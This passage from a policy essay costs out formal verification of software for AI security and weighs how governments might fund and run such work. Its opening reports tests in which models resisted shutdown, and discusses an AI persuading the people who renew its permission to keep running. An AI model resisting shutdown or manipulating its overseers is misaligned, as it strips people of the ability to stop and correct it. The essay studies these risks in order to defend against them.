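Thorstad summarises the most thorough test so far, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues studied thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time without instructions to allow it. Telling them to allow it reduced this to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that this instruction took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found no resistance in three leading models after explaining to them exactly how to comply.

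These models all date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about models of late 2026. The results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, which is reassuring. But a test cannot establish that the rate is zero. If a model complies in all 100 trials, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate a company that runs a million jobs a day would see 30,000 failures a day.

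### Putting the switch out of reach

Engineers can avoid proving part of the second claim by proving more about the first. If the permission controller is a separate device with no connection to the AI's computers, a proof that their output cannot alter the controller holds regardless of the AI's goals. The seL4 kernel offers a weaker form of this protection when the controller and the AI have to share a machine. Neither approach requires engineers to define resistance, because the proof covers every possible output.

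The AI can still influence the people in charge, since it has to communicate with someone to be useful. Timed permissions seem to help because the chips stop if everyone does nothing, whereas an ordinary off switch leaves them running. But nobody is going to sign a permission every 15 seconds, so a server would do it, and the chips would then run until somebody decided to stop the server. One remedy is to make the server depend on a permission that two people must renew each day, after reviewing what the AI has been doing. An AI trying to keep running would then have to convince both of them every day, and mathematical proof cannot rule out that it would succeed.

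## What a larger programme would cost and who could run it

The controller that cuts power to a rack of AI chips is a small program that a few specialists could prove correct. The rest of the software in a data centre is much larger, and no government appears to have published a budget for verifying it. An estimate can start from the seL4 kernel, whose proofs took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. If a person-year costs $200,000, including overheads, the proofs cost $5.4 million, or about $580 a line.

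The Great Refactor proposes converting 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust. Proving that much code correct by hand would cost $58 billion and take 290,000 person-years. The world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in 2006, and they would have needed at least 58 years to finish the work. The Great Refactor budgets only $1 a line, or $100 million in total, but that covers only memory safety.

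### What remains when proofs are cheap

AI can reduce the work of writing proofs, but somebody still has to decide what to prove, persuade people to use the result and keep it up to date. A simple model can include the cost of these tasks.

- Proofs cost $580 a line, divided by however much AI reduces the labour.
- Specifications and their review cost $4 a line. This assumes one line of specification for every five lines of code, and a specialist who can settle 50 lines of specification a day while AI does the drafting. In 200 working days the specialist settles 10,000 lines, at $20 each.
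- Integration costs $1 a line, for adapting the code and helping users switch to it.
- Five years of upkeep adds a quarter to everything else, if 5% of the code changes each year and a changed line costs as much as a new one.

Only the first figure comes from a finished project. The others are guesses, which readers can replace with better ones. The model gives these costs for 100 million lines, in millions of dollars.

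| Reduction in proof labour | Proofs | Specifications and integration | Upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58,000 | 500 | 14,600 | 73,100 |
| 10 times | 5,800 | 500 | 1,600 | 7,900 |
| 100 times | 580 | 500 | 270 | 1,350 |
| 1,000 times | 58 | 500 | 140 | 700 |

The first tenfold reduction in the cost of proofs saves $65 billion, while the last saves only $650 million. Even if proofs were free, the programme would still cost $625 million, and that figure would depend mostly on the guess about specifications. If a specialist could settle only ten lines of specification a day, every total in the table would rise by $2 billion.

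### How far the cost has fallen

The best evidence about a whole kernel comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching system of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. If both of them worked on it full time, that is 0.56 person-years, or $17 a line at the same rate of pay. This is about one thirty-fifth of seL4's cost per line. Applying that 35-fold reduction in the model gives a total of $2.7 billion.

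The xv6 proof allows for several processors, interrupts and devices that write directly to memory, all of which make a proof harder. But it does not yet show that one program cannot learn another's data, which the seL4 proof does show. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are unusually expert, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper. They spent much of their effort designing specifications and the layers of the proof. They did not need to read the proof itself, which has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel.

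Other projects report similar or larger savings. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software written and verified by AI agents, estimates a 20- to 40-fold reduction in cost. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of Rust. This is over 100 times cheaper than seL4, but it appears to include only AI usage charges, and cryptography is a favourable case because its standards already specify precisely what the code should compute. Theorem Labs claims a 350-fold saving for *lf-lean*, but that project translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, which is a poor guide to the cost of verifying an operating system.

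The translation project suggests a way to write fewer specifications. Theorem Labs defined a correct translation once and applied the definition to every statement. The Great Refactor could do something similar, since "the Rust program does what the C program did" is a specification that suits any library. However, this specification would preserve the old program's design mistakes and would not determine how the Rust program should behave in cases that C leaves undefined.

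AI can draft individual specifications cheaply too. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of 62 cents per test program. Checking whether the draft is right is the expensive part. In the security software that AI agents verified, one encoder passed its proofs although it worked for only one of the sizes it was meant to support, because nobody had specified that it should work for the others.

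### A million lines first

A government could start with one million lines of code instead of 100 million, choosing those that do most to keep attackers out, such as login servers, cryptographic libraries and the code that isolates programs from one another. HACMS protected a helicopter by verifying only a small part of its software. If proof labour falls tenfold, the model's estimated cost for a million lines is $79 million, almost equal to the entire budget of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. If it falls a hundredfold, the estimate is $13.5 million. Neither figure includes tool research or independent red teams.

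Galois' *High Voltage* describes a small project, already under way and funded by a RAND research centre, to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux that set up encrypted connections. Success would be good evidence about cost, because millions of people use this code and it was not designed to be easy to verify.

The model leaves out chips and buildings, which could easily cost more than the software. For example, fitting treaty-verification hardware to one large data centre could cost more than formally verifying a million lines of code.

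### Britain's October package

Safeguarded AI's £59 million is small compared with the AI package that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced in October 2026. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists items worth £621 million. By the Budget on 28 October, the government was claiming more than £700 million, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) mentions two further security items worth £64 million.

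| Item | £ million | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detection of biological threats, and countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Tests of AI models, and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Searches for flaws in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents that defend networks |
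| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detection of rogue AI agents, and response |
| Cyber security in public services | 24 | Better protection for hospitals, schools and councils |
| Research and procurement contracts | 60 | Depends on what the state orders |
| Investment fund for British AI companies | 60 | Shares in companies |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Skills |
| Regional projects, economic research and a prize | 68 | Mostly unrelated to security |

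The vulnerability centre, the cyber shield and the agentic unit together cost £170 million, nearly three times Safeguarded AI's budget. This money pays for detection and response. Repaired flaws stay fixed, but programmers keep introducing new ones, so the search has to continue for as long as the software changes, and most of the protection ends if the funding does.

The government had good reasons to buy detection first. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that newly discovered flaws had just forced government websites across Europe offline. A formal verification programme could not have helped in time. Faster repairs are valuable too. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a central monitoring service had already cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

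No item in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is specifically for formal verification or memory-safe hardware, though some could pay for them. The plan's cyber shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for security companies. The procurement contracts could also require formal proofs, and the chip academy's graduates might design safer processors. The AI Security Institute's standards could remain in use after its current budget ends if other countries adopt them.

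Making manufacturers liable for cyber breaches may be the most important measure for lasting security, and it would cost almost nothing. Ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable and on how to deal with insecure technology at its source. A manufacturer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to buy verified components every year, regardless of what the government spends.

### The largest proposals

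The Great Refactor requests $100 million, which appears to be the largest sum sought in a detailed plan for making existing software secure by design. Broader appeals usually don't specify a cost. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that markets underinvest in AI assurance research and wants a coordinated federal effort. In a report quoted by SoS-VO (2026), the US Senate Armed Services Committee says formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" in military systems. Such statements can influence the Pentagon but don't appropriate money. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay advising philanthropists, sets the goal of verifying every popular open-source project but gives no total cost.

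The largest plans with cost estimates cover more than verification. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European "CERN for AI" that would need at least €30 billion in its first three years. Most of the money would buy computing power to develop trustworthy AI, and verification would be one of several research topics. At the xv6 proof's cost per line, verifying 100 million lines of code would cost less than a tenth of the €30 billion.

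### Three state programmes of the 1980s

Three computing programmes from the 1980s are closer comparisons for a large programme than the Apollo missions or the Manhattan Project, which supporters often cite. The computing programmes had to compete with a fast-moving private industry, as a new programme would.

| Programme | Goal | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Parallel computers that reason by logic | About $400 million | Working prototypes that found almost no buyers |
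| DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence for a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval planning | About $1 billion | Better parallel computers and speech recognition, but not the promised intelligence |
| SEMATECH, US, 1987–1996 | Recovery of American chip manufacturing | About $850 million, with similar sums from industry | American companies regained the lead in world sales |

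Japan's trade ministry set up an institute staffed by researchers on loan from the country's computer companies. They designed machines for logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. The machines worked, but by 1992 ordinary workstations were cheap and fast enough for most of the same tasks, and few outsiders wanted to learn the project's language. The ministry eventually gave the software away. Critics regard the project as an expensive mistake, while its defenders say it trained a generation of researchers and was never meant to produce goods for sale. Its clearest effect may have been abroad, since fear of Japanese success helped persuade Britain and the United States to fund programmes of their own.

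One of these was Strategic Computing, in which DARPA planned to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together, then combine them in military machines. Its driverless vehicle could eventually follow a road slowly, but shadows easily caused it to make errors. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that DARPA never connected the parts into the machine intelligence it had promised. Supporters credit the programme with making parallel computing practical, though some of the companies it helped had few other customers. Thinking Machines, the best known, went bankrupt in 1994 after DARPA's orders declined.

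SEMATECH had a narrower goal and made industry pay half. Its 14 founding companies first planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but were reluctant to share their best ideas with competitors. The consortium instead turned to improving the equipment they all bought. American chip makers recovered by the early 1990s, but nobody can say how much SEMATECH contributed. A trade agreement with Japan, Intel's success with microprocessors and cheap Korean memory chips also helped.

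The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH's members had cut their own research spending by about 9%. This could mean that the consortium had eliminated duplicated work, as intended, or that taxpayers had paid for research the companies would have done anyway.

A verification programme could repeat Japan's mistake of building a special language or machine that ordinary products soon overtake. Safeguarded AI's toolkit already runs this risk. SEMATECH is the better model, partly because it worked on something its members already needed to buy. Requiring large software companies to share the cost would also test whether they want the results.

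### Who should run it

A research agency such as DARPA or ARIA is good at trying things that may fail, and can stop them quickly, as ARIA did with its £18 million competition. It is less suited to maintaining software for decades. Proofs need maintenance because programs change, and a proof soon applies only to an old version of the program unless someone updates it. In the cost model, five years of upkeep accounts for a fifth of the total.

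The Great Refactor's focused research organisation would be temporary, so a permanent foundation would have to take over its libraries. Bradley and Sastry suggest that the government release funding in stages, as the organisation secures code that public services depend on. This would limit the loss if the project failed.

An advance purchase lets the state pay only for success. Britain is using one to buy AI chips, and verified software suits the method even better. The buyer could publish a specification and promise a fixed sum to whoever first submits a program with a proof that passes the checker. The winner could be a large company, a student or an AI agent.

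The contract would have to define success carefully. *Vero* (2026) measured what AI agents spent on verifying whole collections of code. The weakest agents cost the least per requirement met, about 50 cents, because they did the easy ones and left the rest. The most capable agent cost the least per finished collection, at $106 compared with $182 to $464 for the others. If a government paid per theorem, sellers would prove many easy theorems and leave the hard ones. They would also look for gaps in the specification, so the government should offer rewards for finding mistakes in it before offering any for proofs.

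Procurement rules cost little to write, but they work only if suitable products exist and departments obey the rules, which American agencies in the 1980s did not. Bradley and Sastry recommend purchasing guidelines that favour memory-safe software, which are easier to follow than a strict requirement. The British government can also help create suitable products by buying them early. According to *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, one of the government's contests will support technology for testing the security of AI agents, with the state as a first customer.

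Regulation reaches companies that don't sell to the government, but it needs competent inspectors. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Few people today could inspect verified software, because they would have to read specifications and notice what they omit. Liability is simpler to administer, provided it falls on companies that sell products and not on volunteers who give away the code inside them.

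An international institute could share the cost of specifications, proof checkers and basic libraries, which every country needs. Proofs are easy to share because each country can check them on its own computers without trusting the institute or its other members. Shared access would also protect smaller states from being cut off. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, though Britain's AI Security Institute was later able to resume its tests. But an institute would probably be slow to set up, and its members would be unwilling to share designs for their most secure data centres.

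The best arrangement is probably for a permanent body, preferably an international one, to handle specifications and upkeep, and for the proofs to be bought through open competitions. Research agencies could then concentrate on hardware and on kinds of system that nobody yet knows how to specify.

### If private AI overtakes the plan

Any five-year plan for verification could be obsolete in its second year. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) finds that general coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write better proofs than research systems built for the purpose. In a talk published by Lean, Microsoft's Son Ho is quoted as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." If companies will soon prove their software correct for their own reasons, public money spent on proofs today is largely wasted.

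This is a strong argument against funding specialised proof tools, and Bradley and Sastry partly accept it. They would put little money into elaborate translation software because they expect general AI models to solve many of the remaining problems. A government that expects proofs to become ten times cheaper should begin with specifications and training, and buy most of the proofs later. But it should not postpone work on the most exposed programs, because the same AI models also make attacks cheaper.

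Whether specifications will remain expensive is disputed. The advice to philanthropists says that much of what old software is supposed to do is recorded only in emails, bug reports and people's memories, so an AI that rewrites the program may never learn that a strange feature was deliberate. Adam Chlipala, a professor at MIT who works on verified software, replies in a comment that this will matter little in the long run. He suggests that AI could redesign a whole nuclear power station from the simpler requirement that it produce electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the requirements for one old controller.

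Another commenter thinks a good choice of target makes specification easy. Nobody can write down everything Linux should do, but "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it" is close to a specification. This is a good reason to start with isolation, but it does not help with a pension payment system, whose whole purpose is to apply complicated rules. Chlipala may be right about the distant future, but hospitals and power stations will keep running old software for many years before anyone redesigns it.

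Cheaper proofs also do not ensure that verified software gets used. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists lack of adoption as a barrier alongside cost and missing tools. One of its examples is COBOL, an old language still common in banks and government. COBOL has many incompatible versions, so even defining precisely what a program means would take work. AI companies have little reason to pay for that work, or to help a small hospital replace its software.

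Private firms also cannot easily supply public trust. A company that proves its product meets a specification it wrote itself has shown only that the product meets a standard the company chose. Ammann points out that a proof is useful only to the extent that others will act on it, as when a regulator accepts a manufacturer's evidence. Others would accept a proof more readily if a public body owned the specification.

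### Skills, secrecy and suppliers

The cost model's $400 million for specifications would employ 400 specialists for five years. The essay for philanthropists suggests finding them through fellowships, summer schools and online courses of two or three months. According to the essay, leaders are likely to be harder to hire than staff, because the most experienced researchers have other commitments and many distrust AI. Chlipala would put more money into universities, and bets that one American research group gives more people good training for this work than all AI-safety fellowships combined. He runs such a group, so he is not a neutral judge, but the best specialists have mostly come from doctoral programmes. A doctorate can take longer than the whole programme, so the first reviewers would have to be working engineers trained on short courses.

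Most of the work can be public. A specification benefits from many readers, and a finished proof gives attackers little help. An unfinished proof can be dangerous, because the step that fails may point to a flaw. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, a teaching system, where they hardly matter. The same work on Linux could expose flaws in millions of servers, so the programme would need to report them privately and publish its proofs after the repairs. Plans for guarding model weights would have to stay secret for longer, which is a reason to keep them in a separate organisation.

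Dependence on a few AI companies may be the hardest of these problems to avoid. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the £165 million the government is spending on the whole biosecurity initiative. The government's AI Security Institute also tests those companies' models. A verification programme would be an obvious candidate for similar gifts. It might then choose targets that suit its donors, or be unable to afford the models once the credits ran out.

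Proof checkers reduce dependence on any one AI company, because the programme could accept a checked proof from any company's model and change suppliers when prices rose. No comparable tool can confirm that a specification matches what the public needs, so a company that sells proofs to the programme should not have the final say over the specifications.
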